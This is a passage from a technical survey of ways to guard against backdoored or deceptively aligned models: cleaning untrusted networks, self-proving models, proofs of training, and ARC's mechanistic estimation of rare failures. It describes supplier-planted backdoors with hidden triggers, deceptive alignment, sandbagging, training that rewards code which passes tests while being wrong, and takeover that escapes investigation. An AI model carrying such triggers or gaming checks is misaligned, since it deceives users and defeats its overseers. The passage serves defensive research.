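Goldwasser and colleagues compare their approach to washing one's hands, which removes any germs without anyone having to check for them first. Their method builds on self-correction, an idea from the 1980s. Suppose a program for adding and subtracting numbers modulo N gives wrong results on a random 15% of its inputs, and someone needs x + y. They pick a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it again to add the two results. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time, so repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common result almost always gives the right sum.

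This works because the correct answers to different questions are related. To use the idea on a network, the bank must know a similar relation among the correct answers. The bank doesn't have to trust the supplier, because the supplier can choose the network but not the correct answers. The network must also be accurate on average, which the bank can check with random examples.

The goal is for the cleaned answers to be almost the same as those of a reference model that does not depend on the supplier, whichever accurate network the supplier delivers. The cleaned answers may still be wrong on some inputs, but the supplier cannot choose which inputs those are.

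When the correct answers are close to a linear function of n numbers, the bank can clean one answer at a time. For an input x*, it picks two random points on a line through x*, runs the network on both, and extrapolates linearly from their scores to x*. It repeats this and takes the median of the results. Each point, considered alone, is uniformly distributed over all possible inputs, so it probably misses the few inputs that the supplier corrupted, even if the supplier chose x*. Smoothing lacks this protection because it only uses inputs near x*.

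The bank must favor points far from x*. In a 100-dimensional ball, only 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the volume lies within half the radius of the center. If x* is the center and the bank picks points evenly along a radius, half of them fall in that tiny region, where a supplier could corrupt every answer without affecting the measured accuracy. But favoring distant points makes small errors grow, because two points far from x* but close to each other determine the line's height at x* poorly. The error increases by a factor proportional to n. For n = 1,000, the theorem guarantees a final error of at most 0.1 only if the network is accurate to within 0.000005 on most inputs.

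Within that final margin, the supplier can still control the answer completely. If the noise in the correct labels is harmless, Goldwasser and colleagues can compare the network with some honestly labeled examples and so prevent the supplier from pushing the answers up or down on average. The supplier can still make the answers more variable.

The same method works for polynomials of degree k, with k + 1 points on each line, but the error can grow by a factor of about (nk²)ᵏ. For n = 1,000 and k = 2, that is about 16 million, leaving out a constant. The basic linear method and the polynomial one need no labeled examples, whereas learning from scratch takes about n for a linear function and exponentially many in k for a polynomial.

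A third method produces an entire clean model. It applies when the inputs are uniformly random bits, written as +1 and −1, and the correct answer is close to a sum of a few large terms. Each term is a weight times a product of some of the bits. For example, "x₁ and x₂" equals

−½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₁x₂.

An accurate network must contain all the large terms, whatever else the supplier did to it. The bank uses a known algorithm to find these terms by querying the network, then estimates their weights from clean examples.

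This class includes decision trees whose depth is at most the logarithm of n, the number of input bits. The cleaning takes polynomial time if the network errs on at most about 1/n² of inputs. The standard method for learning such functions from random examples alone takes about n^(log n) steps, or 10³⁰ for n = 1,000, and researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method exists. For these functions, the bank saves a great deal of work by using an untrusted supplier's network, and it can still remove any backdoor.

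Goldwasser and colleagues contrast their assumptions with those of the random-trigger game, in which the attacker chooses the distribution and the original function but the trigger is drawn at random. In their own setting, the attacker chooses the input, but not the distribution or the correct answers. Their defender only queries the network, whereas the defender in the game can read it. They also prove that no method of their kind works for every distribution of inputs, and they describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could one day protect real models. Nobody has found a relation among correct answers that would let a defender apply these theorems to loan applications, let alone to requests for a language model.

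## Can each answer, or the training run, come with a proof?

A user who can neither inspect nor clean an untrusted model can demand a proof with every answer. Suppose someone asks a model for the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, and it answers 53. It can prove this by adding two more numbers, 1 and −1. The user checks that 53 divides both 212 and 159, and that

1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53.

Any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides the left-hand side, so it divides 53 and cannot be larger than 53. No wrong answer has such a proof. The answer 51 fails because 51 does not divide 212. The answer 1 divides both numbers, but every sum of multiples of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53, so no pair of integers makes the sum equal 1. The check takes two multiplications, an addition and two divisions, and it works no matter who trained the model.

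### Proofs in which the checker asks questions

In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing time questions a prover it does not trust. Random questions let the verifier check claims that otherwise seem to need extremely long proofs.

Suppose the prover claims that the formula "x₁ or x₂" has exactly three satisfying assignments. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ equals 1 for a satisfying assignment and 0 otherwise, so its values at the four assignments should add up to 3. The check runs as follows:

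1. The prover adds up the expression over both values of x₂, leaves x₁ as an unknown, and sends the result, x₁ + 1.
2. The verifier checks that the values of x₁ + 1 at x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 1 add up to 3.
3. The verifier sets x₁ to a random number, such as 10. If the prover was honest, the remaining sum over x₂ is 11.
4. Only one variable is left, so the verifier adds up the values itself: 10 for x₂ = 0 and 1 for x₂ = 1.

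A prover who falsely claims four assignments has to send a different straight line in step 1. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so if the verifier picks x₁ at random from a million numbers, the false claim passes with probability at most one in a million. For a formula with 100 variables, the prover sends curves instead of lines, and the check takes about 100 such rounds instead of 2¹⁰⁰ additions.

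The same method can prove that a formula has no satisfying assignment, and therefore that a network built from it has no bad input. *Self-Proving Models* (Paradise, 2026) cites a more general theorem from around 1990, which states that every claim a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory has an interactive proof with an efficient verifier. The theorem does not make networks easy to verify, because the prover may need exponential time.

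### Models that prove their own answers

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, an earlier version of their 2025 paper on worst-case and average-case guarantees, propose training a model to be the prover. The model receives an input x, gives an answer y, and then responds to questions from a verifier V, a program that someone has written by hand for one kind of task. V has two properties:

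- Completeness: for every input, some honest prover always convinces V of the correct answer.
- Soundness: for every input, every wrong answer and every prover, V accepts with probability at most s.

For the greatest common divisor, s is 0. The model is β-self-proving if

Pr[V accepts the model's answer] ≥ β, for x drawn from D.

Such a model answers correctly with probability at least β − s. Anyone can estimate β by running V on fresh inputs, without knowing the correct answers.

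This definition makes a worst-case claim about the verifier and a typical-case claim about the model. Someone proves once that V, a short program, is sound. Nobody has to prove anything about the network, which only needs to do well on ordinary inputs. If the inputs change after release, the user may see more answers without a valid proof, but V will still reject wrong answers.

Soundness also holds for any weights and any amount of computing time. If Snoogle supplied the model, a trigger could stop it from proving its answers but could not make V accept a wrong one, except with probability s. The same is true of a deceptively aligned model. Undetectable backdoors do not undermine this guarantee, because V checks a single answer rather than the network. The user should limit retries, though, because with s = 0.001, a dishonest model that gets 1,000 attempts at one question has up to a 63%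 chance of getting a wrong answer accepted.

### Learning to prove

Amit and colleagues give two training methods. In one, transcript learning, the developer records conversations in which an honest prover convinces V, and trains the model to reproduce the prover's side. If honest proofs are hard to find, the developer can sometimes start from the proof and construct a matching problem. For example, factoring p − 1 for a given large prime p is hard, but the developer can easily multiply some known primes, add 1, and test whether the result is prime. But a model trained on such problems may learn patterns specific to the program that generated them.

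In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model produces its own answers and proofs, and the developer adjusts the weights only when V accepts. This needs no honest prover, but V must already accept some of the model's proofs, so the developer may have to start with transcript learning.

The experiment used a small transformer with 6.3 million weights and pairs of numbers up to 10,000. The proof was the pair of multipliers from the example above. On 1,000 new pairs, the results were:

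| Training | Correct answers | Proved answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Transcripts | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcripts, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcripts with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

After plain transcript learning, 38.5% of the answers were correct but unproved, so a careful user would have to discard them. Models shown intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for this problem, proved nearly all of their correct answers. They also proved more answers than they could have by carrying out only as many steps as their training examples contained. The verifier feedback run took over a month on one graphics processor.

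This experiment shows that a network can learn to prove its answers, but nobody needs a network for this task, since Euclid's algorithm is fast. Each skill also required its own model. AI systems that write mathematical proofs in a formal language such as Lean fit the same definition and go much further. For example, readers of the computer-checked refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis don't have to trust the models that found them, though they do have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means.

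Amit and colleagues note that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now a common way to train language models, implements their second method. But the checks in such training are often not sound. For example, a program can pass every unit test and still be wrong, and training then rewards the error.

Some researchers train the verifier as well, as in *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), which could allow proofs for tasks where nobody can write a verifier by hand. But soundness for every input is then a claim about another trained network, and is as hard to establish as any other such claim. A person can also be the verifier, but *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) acknowledges that its authors' earlier guarantees assumed an idealized human verifier.

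### Is the model close to the best available?

Most buyers want to know whether a model is good overall, not whether one answer is right. *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026) gives the example of a seller who asks $1,000,000 for a model with 80% accuracy. The buyer can check the accuracy on fresh examples, but whether 80% is good depends on what the best model of its kind would achieve.

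Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, define the goal as follows. Let L(h) be the error rate of a rule h on the buyer's distribution, and H a class of rules. An honest seller should be able to convince the buyer to accept a rule h with

L(h) ≤ (lowest error rate in H) + ε,

and no seller, however powerful, should be able to convince the buyer to accept a worse one, except with small probability.

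If the buyer knows that some rule in H makes no errors, testing is enough. About 300 examples without a mistake show with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 1%. Learning such a rule from scratch can take on the order of d/ε examples, where d is the VC dimension of H and ε is the error rate allowed. With d = 1,000 and ε = 1%, that is 100,000 examples.

When no rule is perfect, the seller has to prove that no rule in H does much better than the one being sold. Suppose each rule in H approves applicants who earn at least some threshold t and refuses everyone else. The seller points out that 10% of applicants earn less than $40,000 but would repay, and that another 10% earn at least $40,000 but would default. A rule with t at $40,000 or more refuses everyone in the first group, and a rule with a lower t approves everyone in the second, so every rule in H errs on at least 10% of applicants.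 If the seller's rule errs on 12%, it is within two percentage points of the best. To check this, the buyer only has to estimate those three percentages.

For more complicated classes, the seller can send a summary of the whole distribution, which the buyer compares with a sample. For some classes this takes about √d/ε^2.5 examples. Mutreja and Shafer (2022), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, proved that every class needs at least about √d/ε². With d at 13 billion and ε at 1%, this lower bound is about a billion examples, ignoring the constant factor. For at least one class, checking takes almost as many examples as learning.

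The seller can also supply data that is harder for the buyer to get. Some learning algorithms need labels for inputs they choose, while the buyer may have only random labeled examples. The buyer can ask the seller for these labels and hide among the requests some inputs whose labels the buyer already knows. A seller who lies often will probably get at least one of those wrong.

These protocols require the seller to answer each buyer's questions. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) replaces this exchange with a published certificate. An algorithm that uses the data only through averages, as gradient descent does, computes a series of them, each depending on earlier results. Reusing one dataset for k such averages gradually overfits it, so the best methods need about √k examples. The certificate lists the results in advance, so the user's own data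 cannot have influenced which averages were computed, and about log k examples are enough to check them all. For a million averages, √k is 1,000 and ln k is about 14. The guarantee applies to the user's own distribution, even if the seller trained on another. But the user has to repeat roughly the whole computation, so the method reduces the data needed but not the computing time.

All these guarantees hold against every dishonest seller, but they ensure only that the average error is low. A network with Snoogle's signature check has almost the same average error as an honestly trained one, so it would pass.

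### Proving that the training run was honest

A proof of training aims to rule out tampering with the training run. The trainer first publishes commitments to the data and the weights. A commitment is a short string that binds the trainer to specific values without revealing them. The trainer then proves that the stated procedure turns the committed data into the committed weights. The proof can be zero-knowledge, meaning it reveals nothing except that the claim is true.

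Such proof systems turn the arithmetic of training into equations and check them at random points, much like the protocol above for counting satisfying assignments. To let anyone check the proof later, the trainer can compute the random points from a hash of the proof so far instead of waiting for a verifier to choose them. Soundness then holds only against cheaters with limited computing power.

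Early systems handled simple models such as logistic regression. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) calls newer systems feasible for "useful, albeit limited, models". *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers language models but proves only fine-tuning that adjusts a small set of added weights.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves only the finished model's score, which avoids the computation needed to prove the whole run. The trainer commits to the weights before the auditor picks the test texts, so the trainer cannot fit the model to them. The trainer then proves how well the committed model does on those texts. But the proof does not cover how the trainer obtained the weights, and a backdoor would not affect the score unless the auditor happened to pick a text that triggers it.

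*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) uses random spot checks to cover the whole training run. The trainer's software records fingerprints of the data, weights and optimizer state at every update, and replays some updates to check whether they produce the recorded result.

| Source | What is checked | Model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, on the zkDL system | Each training update | 10 million weights | Under a second per update |
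| Liang and colleagues, on the Kaizen system | Each training update | VGG-11, an image classifier | About 15 minutes per update |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Each fine-tuning update | Language model with small added matrices | 17 to 31 seconds per update |
| Liang and colleagues | Score on the auditor's texts | 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights | 41 to 59 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | Score on the auditor's texts | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds |
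| Liu and Sharma | Whole run, by spot checks | 2 billion weights | At most 19% more time and 11% more memory |

At 15 minutes per update, proving a training run of 100,000 updates would take almost three years. Proving a fine-tuning run of 10,000 updates, at 17 seconds each, would take about two days, which is practical. The final proof is about 4 megabytes and takes under 0.2 seconds to check. The figures for the score come from separate measurements of the main operations in a transformer, not from a complete proof.

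Spot checks take little computation, but they give a weaker guarantee. If the software replays 1% of updates, a trainer who falsifies 500 of them has a 0.7% chance of escaping detection, but one who falsifies a single update has a 99% chance. One update may be enough to plant a backdoor if it lets the trainer rewrite the weights freely. The practical version also assumes that the trainer cannot forge the output of an obfuscated program running on the trainer's own machine.

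### Who chose the random numbers?

A proof of training usually shows that *some* random numbers exist for which the stated procedure produces the delivered weights. Such numbers exist for the backdoored cosine network because its supplier tampers only with the random numbers, so even a perfect proof system would accept it.

In the paper on Snoogle, Goldwasser and colleagues list three remedies. The client can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove that it sampled them correctly, or several servers can generate them jointly. To generate them jointly, each server commits to a random string of bits, and the servers reveal their strings only after all have committed. Each bit of the result is 1 if an odd number of servers have a 1 in that position. If at least one server chose its string honestly at random, the result is random. Without commitments, the last server could see the other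 strings before choosing its own, and so force any result. Even with commitments, the last server can block a result by refusing to reveal its string, so the servers need a rule for that case.

A short random seed is enough in practice, because a pseudorandom generator can expand it into all the numbers training needs. The generator has to be trustworthy too. *Applications of Certified Randomness* (2025) notes that Dual_EC_DRBG, a standardized generator, had a backdoor. It proposes using quantum computers to produce numbers with evidence that they are random, and releasing them through a public beacon.

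The seed should also be unpredictable until the trainer has fixed the procedure and the data, or the trainer could tailor them to the seed. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) computes the seed from the latest block of a public blockchain and the trainer's identity. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) computes it from the dataset and a 32-bit number that the trainer may choose. The seed then determines both the initial weights and the order of the data.

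A 32-bit choice lets the trainer try about 4.3 billion seeds, but this barely helps in planting the cosine backdoor. Suppose the secret vector s works only if gᵢ · s is within 0.05 of a half-integer for every hidden unit. An honestly sampled unit meets this condition about one time in ten, so finding a seed that works for even ten units would take about 10 billion tries on average. The trainer could get more seeds by making small changes to the dataset, but each additional unit makes the search ten times as long.

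Trustworthy random numbers also help with the 2026 backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues, where no one can tell from the weights alone whether the trainer knows a key. If the client chose the random numbers, the trainer would have to solve a hard lattice problem to find a key, so a proof of training is evidence that the trainer doesn't have one.

### What an honest run can still produce

A correct proof of training does not show that the model is good. As Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues point out, the trainer may have used skewed data, and even a flawless run on good data can produce a poor model. If the committed data contain 250 poisoned documents, the proof is still valid. Liu and Sharma's method lets a verifier confirm that the trainer did not use a particular text, but the verifier must already know which text to ask about.

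Deceptive alignment is harder still to rule out, because it can arise even when the trainer is honest. If ordinary training on the intended data produces a model with bad aims, a proof of training will only confirm that the run was carried out as stated. Taking random numbers from a trusted source doesn't help, because nobody had to manipulate them to produce the bad aims.

Proofs of individual answers constrain such a model only where someone can write a sound verifier. That is possible for arithmetic, formal mathematics and programs with a precise specification, but not for most requests to an assistant, because of the specification problem.

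Commitments to the training run may still be useful after something goes wrong. If the developer has kept the data and intermediate weights, investigators can check them against the commitments to confirm they are studying the run that produced the model.

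## Can the probability of rare failures be estimated from the weights?

An honest training run could produce a deceptively aligned model that behaves well in every test. The Alignment Research Center hopes to estimate from the weights how often such a model would fail catastrophically, without waiting for a single failure to appear. Winer describes the plan roughly as follows:

1. During training, software looks for structure as it forms in the weights and records it.
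2. An estimator combines this record with the weights and a description of the inputs to compute the probability of a catastrophic failure.
3. Further training adjusts the weights to lower that probability.

*Competing with sampling* (Alignment Research Center, 2025) gives an example of how understanding a network's structure could help estimate the probability of rare failures. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each condition holds for one input in a million, and someone has worked out from the weights that the three are independent. The probability of catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Finding one such failure by testing would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but measuring the three conditions separately takes only about three million. This reduction depends on the conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million,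 a trillion times the estimate.

### What "mechanistic" excludes

The Center calls an estimate mechanistic if it never relies on the assumption that unseen behavior resembles seen behavior, whether of the model, its parts, or anything computed from it. For example, if two neurons are correlated on 100 sampled inputs, a mechanistic estimator can't infer that they are correlated in general without finding the reason. Winer admits that the Center has no precise definition of "mechanistic" and explains the idea with a problem about prime factors.

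The problem is to estimate what share of the numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors, counting repeats. For example, 10 = 2 × 5 qualifies because it has two, while 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three and does not. Suppose someone checks 1,000 random numbers and finds that 520 qualify. Sampling then gives an estimate of 52% for all 1.07 billion numbers, assuming the unchecked ones resemble the checked ones.

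Winer's mechanistic estimator instead assumes that even and odd are equally likely and that the result for one number carries no information about any other. The 1,000 checks therefore correct the estimate only for the numbers checked. They contain 20 more even results than expected, and 20 out of 1.07 billion raises the estimate from 50% to 50.000002%. This is much closer to the truth than 52%. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the surplus of even or odd results stays about as small as it would for coin flips.

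The same estimator would be badly wrong if its assumptions were false. If every number had an even number of prime factors, all 1,000 checks would come out even, but the estimate would stay at about 50% until someone supplied the reason for the pattern. Not updating the estimate on unexplained patterns is useful against a deceptive model, whose good behavior in tests is no evidence about how it behaves elsewhere.

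The Center's main conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that mechanistic estimates need not be worse than sampling. For every network architecture there should be a mechanistic estimator, and for every setting of the weights an explanation not much longer than the weights themselves, such that for every tolerance ε the estimator

- takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network 1/ε² times, and
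- has a squared error of at most ε² times the variance of the network's output.

Averaging 1/ε² random runs gives the same expected error. In one of the Center's examples, a simple calculation estimates that a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. If the explanation includes the fact that only the first ten bits affect the output, the estimator can run all 1,024 combinations of those bits and get the exact answer.

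As stated, the principle has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. The Center closes it by splitting the input into a context c and a remainder x. The estimator must find the average over x for a randomly chosen c, and there are too many values of c for the explanation to list an answer for each.

An explanation is of little use if nobody can find it, so a stronger version of the principle says that for every training algorithm there is an explaining algorithm that takes about as long and produces an adequate explanation. The Center has made the most progress on networks with purely random weights, where there should be nothing to explain.

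### Carrying a distribution through a random network

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain layered networks like the ReLU networks above. Each layer has n units, and the weights are independent Gaussian random numbers. The task is to estimate the average of each output over Gaussian inputs, given the weights of a particular network.

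Cumulant propagation describes the distribution of values in each layer by numbers called cumulants, and calculates the next layer's cumulants from them without running the network on any input. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are zero for a Gaussian distribution, so they measure how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian.

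For example, suppose two hidden units compute max(0, x₁) and max(0, x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are independent standard Gaussian variables. Each unit's output then has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. An output unit subtracts the second output from the first and applies another ReLU. The difference has mean 0 and variance 0.682, so if it were Gaussian, the average final output would be 0.399 × √0.682, or 0.329.

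The correct answer is 0.282. The difference isn't Gaussian, since it is exactly zero whenever both inputs are negative. Its third-order cumulant is zero by symmetry, and including the fourth-order one improves the estimate to 0.313. Increasing the width improves the estimate much more. If the output unit combined 256 such hidden units, adding half and subtracting half, the Gaussian estimate would be off by about 0.04% instead of 17%, because a sum of many small independent terms is nearly Gaussian.

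In deeper layers the units are no longer independent, so the method has to track how they vary together. Wu and colleagues show that if it tracks cumulants up to order K, its mean squared error shrinks as 1/nᴷ, where n is the network's width. Different units in a wide random network are only weakly correlated, so a rough formula is good enough for pairs of them. But a unit's relation to itself does not weaken with width, so terms that involve it need a more exact treatment. Without that and one further correction, the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider.

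### How much better than sampling?

To reach a mean squared error of about ε², sampling needs 1/ε² runs of roughly n² steps each. The best version of cumulant propagation needs about n/ε² steps in total, so it is faster by a factor of n, up to a constant. The proof covers networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, and requires ε² to be at most about 1/n². Wu and colleagues expect it to extend to ReLUs, which they used in their experiments.

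At width 256 and with equal computation, the best versions had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling in networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less in networks with four. With eight layers, the versions that tracked cumulants up to fourth order did worse than sampling. Errors build up from layer to layer, and Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows as (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. These comparisons measure computation in arithmetic operations. In running time, the method is often slower than sampling. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* attributes this to code that nobody has seriously optimized.

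The advantage grows for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 only if its input exceeds 3, so the average output became a small probability. With about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network, cumulant propagation had a typical error of less than 30% for probabilities around two in a million. With that many runs, sampling would produce no events about 99% of the time and would otherwise overestimate the probability about a hundredfold. Cumulant propagation remained better than every alternative they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than one in 5,695.

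The estimates are also differentiable, so gradient descent can lower them directly. Wu and colleagues used this to train a network of width 8 to imitate one of width 16, though slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. In the long term, this approach could help discourage dangerous events that are too rare to occur during ordinary training. Such events don't affect the loss on the training examples, but a mechanistic estimate of the loss could include them.

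This is a typical-case result. The estimator uses the weights of one particular network, unlike theories that describe only an average over networks, but its accuracy is guaranteed only on average over random weights. If the mean squared error is ε², then at most 1% of random networks have a squared error above 100ε². Someone choosing the weights could pick one of these networks, and the theorem does not rule out that training produces one.

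### A public contest

In 2026 the Alignment Research Center and the company AIcrowd invited the public to improve on these methods. Contestants wrote programs that estimate the average outputs of random ReLU networks within a fixed computing budget. They could use any method, including sampling, but the Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* strongly predicted that the best possible algorithms would not use sampling at all.

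In the first full round, however, the best entries tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The networks in that round had 32 layers of 256 units each. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant's survey of the published entries, explains that cumulant propagation did poorly because errors in the estimated means pass from layer to layer without fading, and so accumulate. The gain from tracking third-order cumulants fell from a factor of 46 with 4 layers to 1.3 with 32, and tracking fourth-order cumulants through 32 layers needed more than 122 gigabytes of memory.

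Reading the weights still helped. One successful team used a rough Gaussian calculation to find neurons that are almost always off or almost always on, handled those with little computation, and applied its samples to the rest. Others subtracted a mechanistic estimate from their samples to reduce noise. The leaders published nothing, so the survey could not establish how they did it.

For the second round, the organizers made the networks wider (1,024 units) and shallower (16 layers) to give cumulant propagation a better chance. 504aldo's *Everything we tried* describes an entry that tracked cumulants up to third order and ranked about tenth on the interim public leaderboard. Its mean squared error was 2.13 × 10⁻⁸, using a quarter of the permitted computation. By a rough calculation, plain sampling would have had at least 50 times that error with the same computation. According to the AIcrowd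 contest page, a rerun on unseen networks decides the prizes. Both rounds fit the theory that mechanistic methods get better with width and worse with depth, but the networks had random weights, so the results don't show how well these methods would work on trained networks.

### Rare outputs of small trained transformers

The Center had tried trained networks earlier, with less success. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested estimation methods on language models with one, two and four layers. As a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe, they used the event that a model ranked a chosen token, such as "tree", as the most likely next one. Each input was a string of independently drawn tokens. Hilton said in a 2025 talk that the chosen tokens had between a one in a billion and a one in 100,000 chance of being ranked first,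 while each method could use only about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model. To get the correct probabilities for comparison, they ran each model a billion times.

Importance sampling did best. It makes the rare event more common, then corrects the estimate to account for this. Suppose the model predicts "tree" only after a certain word that appears in one input in a million. A tester can put this word in half the inputs and count each resulting "tree" as two millionths of an event. Wu and Hilton used gradients to find such words, since gradients indicate how each input token affects the score for "tree".

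The best method based on the model's internals came second. It split the final internal state from each sampled input into two parts and combined every first part with every second part, so 1,000 samples gave a million artificial ones. This assumes the two parts are independent. Plain sampling and fitting a Gaussian distribution did worst. The second-place method used only the last layer, so the result does not show how well a method that followed the computation through all the layers would do.

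Sampling methods are still improving. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks a rare event into a chain of more common steps and multiplies their probabilities, so nine steps with a probability of one in ten each give one in a billion. Such methods need some sign that an input is getting closer to a failure. There is no such sign when a model misbehaves only on inputs whose hash begins with 80 zeros, which is one of Hilton's reasons for expecting that worst-case problems require looking inside the model.

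### From random weights to trained ones

Training creates patterns that low-order cumulants miss. Suppose 30 units each output +1 or −1, the first 29 are independent and random, and the last is always the product of the others. Any 29 of the units are independent, so the dependence appears only in a 30th-order cumulant. A layer of 256 units has about 10⁷² entries of that order. The estimator cannot compute them all, but it could easily use the right one if given its location. The Center calls this kind of information advice. It compares its plan to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case. The inductive step, which is still missing, would be an algorithm that updates the advice after each step of training.

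The Center expects such advice to exist because of what it calls the no-coincidence principle: if something happens that a reasonable calculation makes look wildly improbable, there is a structural reason. Winer's examples include a random reversible circuit that turns out to leave every input unchanged. A reversible circuit on three bits rearranges eight possible inputs, so if all 40,320 arrangements were equally likely, this would happen about once in that many circuits. With more bits, it quickly becomes so improbable that one would look for a reason, such as the second half of the circuit undoing the first. In the same way, if a trained network's average output is far from the estimate that works for random networks, training must have produced some structure that explains the difference.

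Nobody has proved the principle, and even if a reason exists, it may be hard to find. The Center began with networks that have one very wide hidden layer, where training sets only the weights after that layer. Cumulant propagation can fail on these networks because the largest cumulants may be of high order. The Center proposed approximating the network by a polynomial and giving the polynomial's coefficients to the estimator as advice. The estimator must then sum an infinite series built from those coefficients. In 2025 the Center could compute this sum by brute force only if the hidden layer was enormously wider than the input, and it was still looking for an efficient method for other cases. It has also suggested describing trained weights as a random draw from some more structured distribution, but it doesn't expect this to work in its simplest form.

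If someone chose a network maliciously, its finished weights may not be enough to estimate the probability of rare failures, because the supplier could have obfuscated them. The Center therefore plans to watch the training run and record each piece of structure as it forms, before later training steps can obscure it. If explaining the network takes as much computation as training it, this roughly doubles the total computation.

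The estimator would not check whether the advice is true. The Center considers this acceptable when the explaining algorithm observes the real training run. But a bank that buys a network from Snoogle would also have to trust Snoogle's advice, or demand proof that Snoogle ran both algorithms honestly. The Center notes that making the estimator verify the advice would multiply its running time by the number of weights. For a model with 13 billion weights, a one-second estimate could then take about 400 years.

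### Matolcsi's objections

The Alignment Research Center's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* introduces three posts in which David Matolcsi, a former researcher there, challenges the plan. One objection concerns mechanistic anomaly detection, an optional part of the plan. This method would explain why a model normally does well and raise an alarm when it seems to do well on some input for a different reason. Matolcsi doubts that it could distinguish dangerous anomalies from harmless ones, since an unfamiliar topic might also make a model compute its answer in an unusual way. If one input in a thousand were unusual but harmless and one in a billion were dangerous, there would be a million false alarms for every real one.

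The Center has no worked-out answer to this. Winer writes that nobody has turned anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that the problem is mostly set aside for now. Paul Christiano, who returned to lead the Center in 2026, suggests estimating consequences instead. In a discussion of *Returning to ARC*, he gives the example of a chess program that sometimes plays badly on purpose. The estimator would never report that the program isn't trying, but its estimate of the chance of winning would drop in those games. For a possible takeover, one could estimate how likely an investigation would be to find something horribly wrong. Christiano concedes that this fails if the model can take over in a way that no investigation would detect.

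Matolcsi also objects that some triggers may be too rare for an estimate to help. The earlier example of a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the prime factors of a famous 600-digit number shows the problem. If random inputs contain the factors with a probability of around 10⁻³⁰⁰, even a perfect estimate of the risk will be negligible, and training against it will change almost nothing. The model is still dangerous, because someone may factor the number one day.

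The developer must therefore choose a distribution in which the trigger is less rare. Hilton gives the example of the model that behaves differently from 2032 on. Nobody can write a convincing newspaper from 2032, but a developer can randomize the president's name and other details, so that a few of the resulting documents might trigger the change in behavior. Suppose three neurons each detect a different one of these details, and each activates on one document in a thousand. An estimator that found these neurons could calculate that all three activate on about one document in a billion, without anyone producing such a document.

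Hilton also suggests describing a distribution by a condition, such as "all inputs whose hash begins with a long string of zeros", so that the estimator covers inputs that nobody can find. A condition such as "all inputs that contain the factors of this number" might also work. This is a good reply if the developer can guess, even broadly, what kind of trigger to worry about, but it doesn't help with a trigger that no one thinks to include.

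Matolcsi's most basic objection is that nobody knows how to find the explanations. The Alignment Research Center's own *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* had identified this as the main technical risk. A large model does too many things to explain completely, so the search has to prioritize some over others. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* describes the Center's intended solution as a score for how important each thing is to explain, combined with a limit on compute. Matolcsi considers this prioritization crucial for explaining anything interesting, but writes that "it seems extremely hard, and we don't know how to do it."

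Part of the difficulty is that a language model's success depends on both facts about the world and its own computation. One reply from the Center's side is that researchers can now study purely computational systems separately, and couldn't blame a failure there on unexplained facts about the world. Another reply is that Matolcsi's account of the overall plan is fair, but that the case for the research rests on a more modest goal, a formal theory of such explanations that researchers can convincingly apply to neural networks.

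Christiano says the plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. He thinks this is very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained almost every surprising pattern they have found. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, so if gradient descent can find a network, it can also find an explanation of how that network works. He gives this less than a 50% chance, which concedes much of Matolcsi's point.

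The evidence so far doesn't settle the second bet. The Center cannot yet fully explain even the tiny trained networks in its own test collection, AlgZoo, and Christiano says doing so would be a huge milestone. He gives the Center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems can replace its researchers, and thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.
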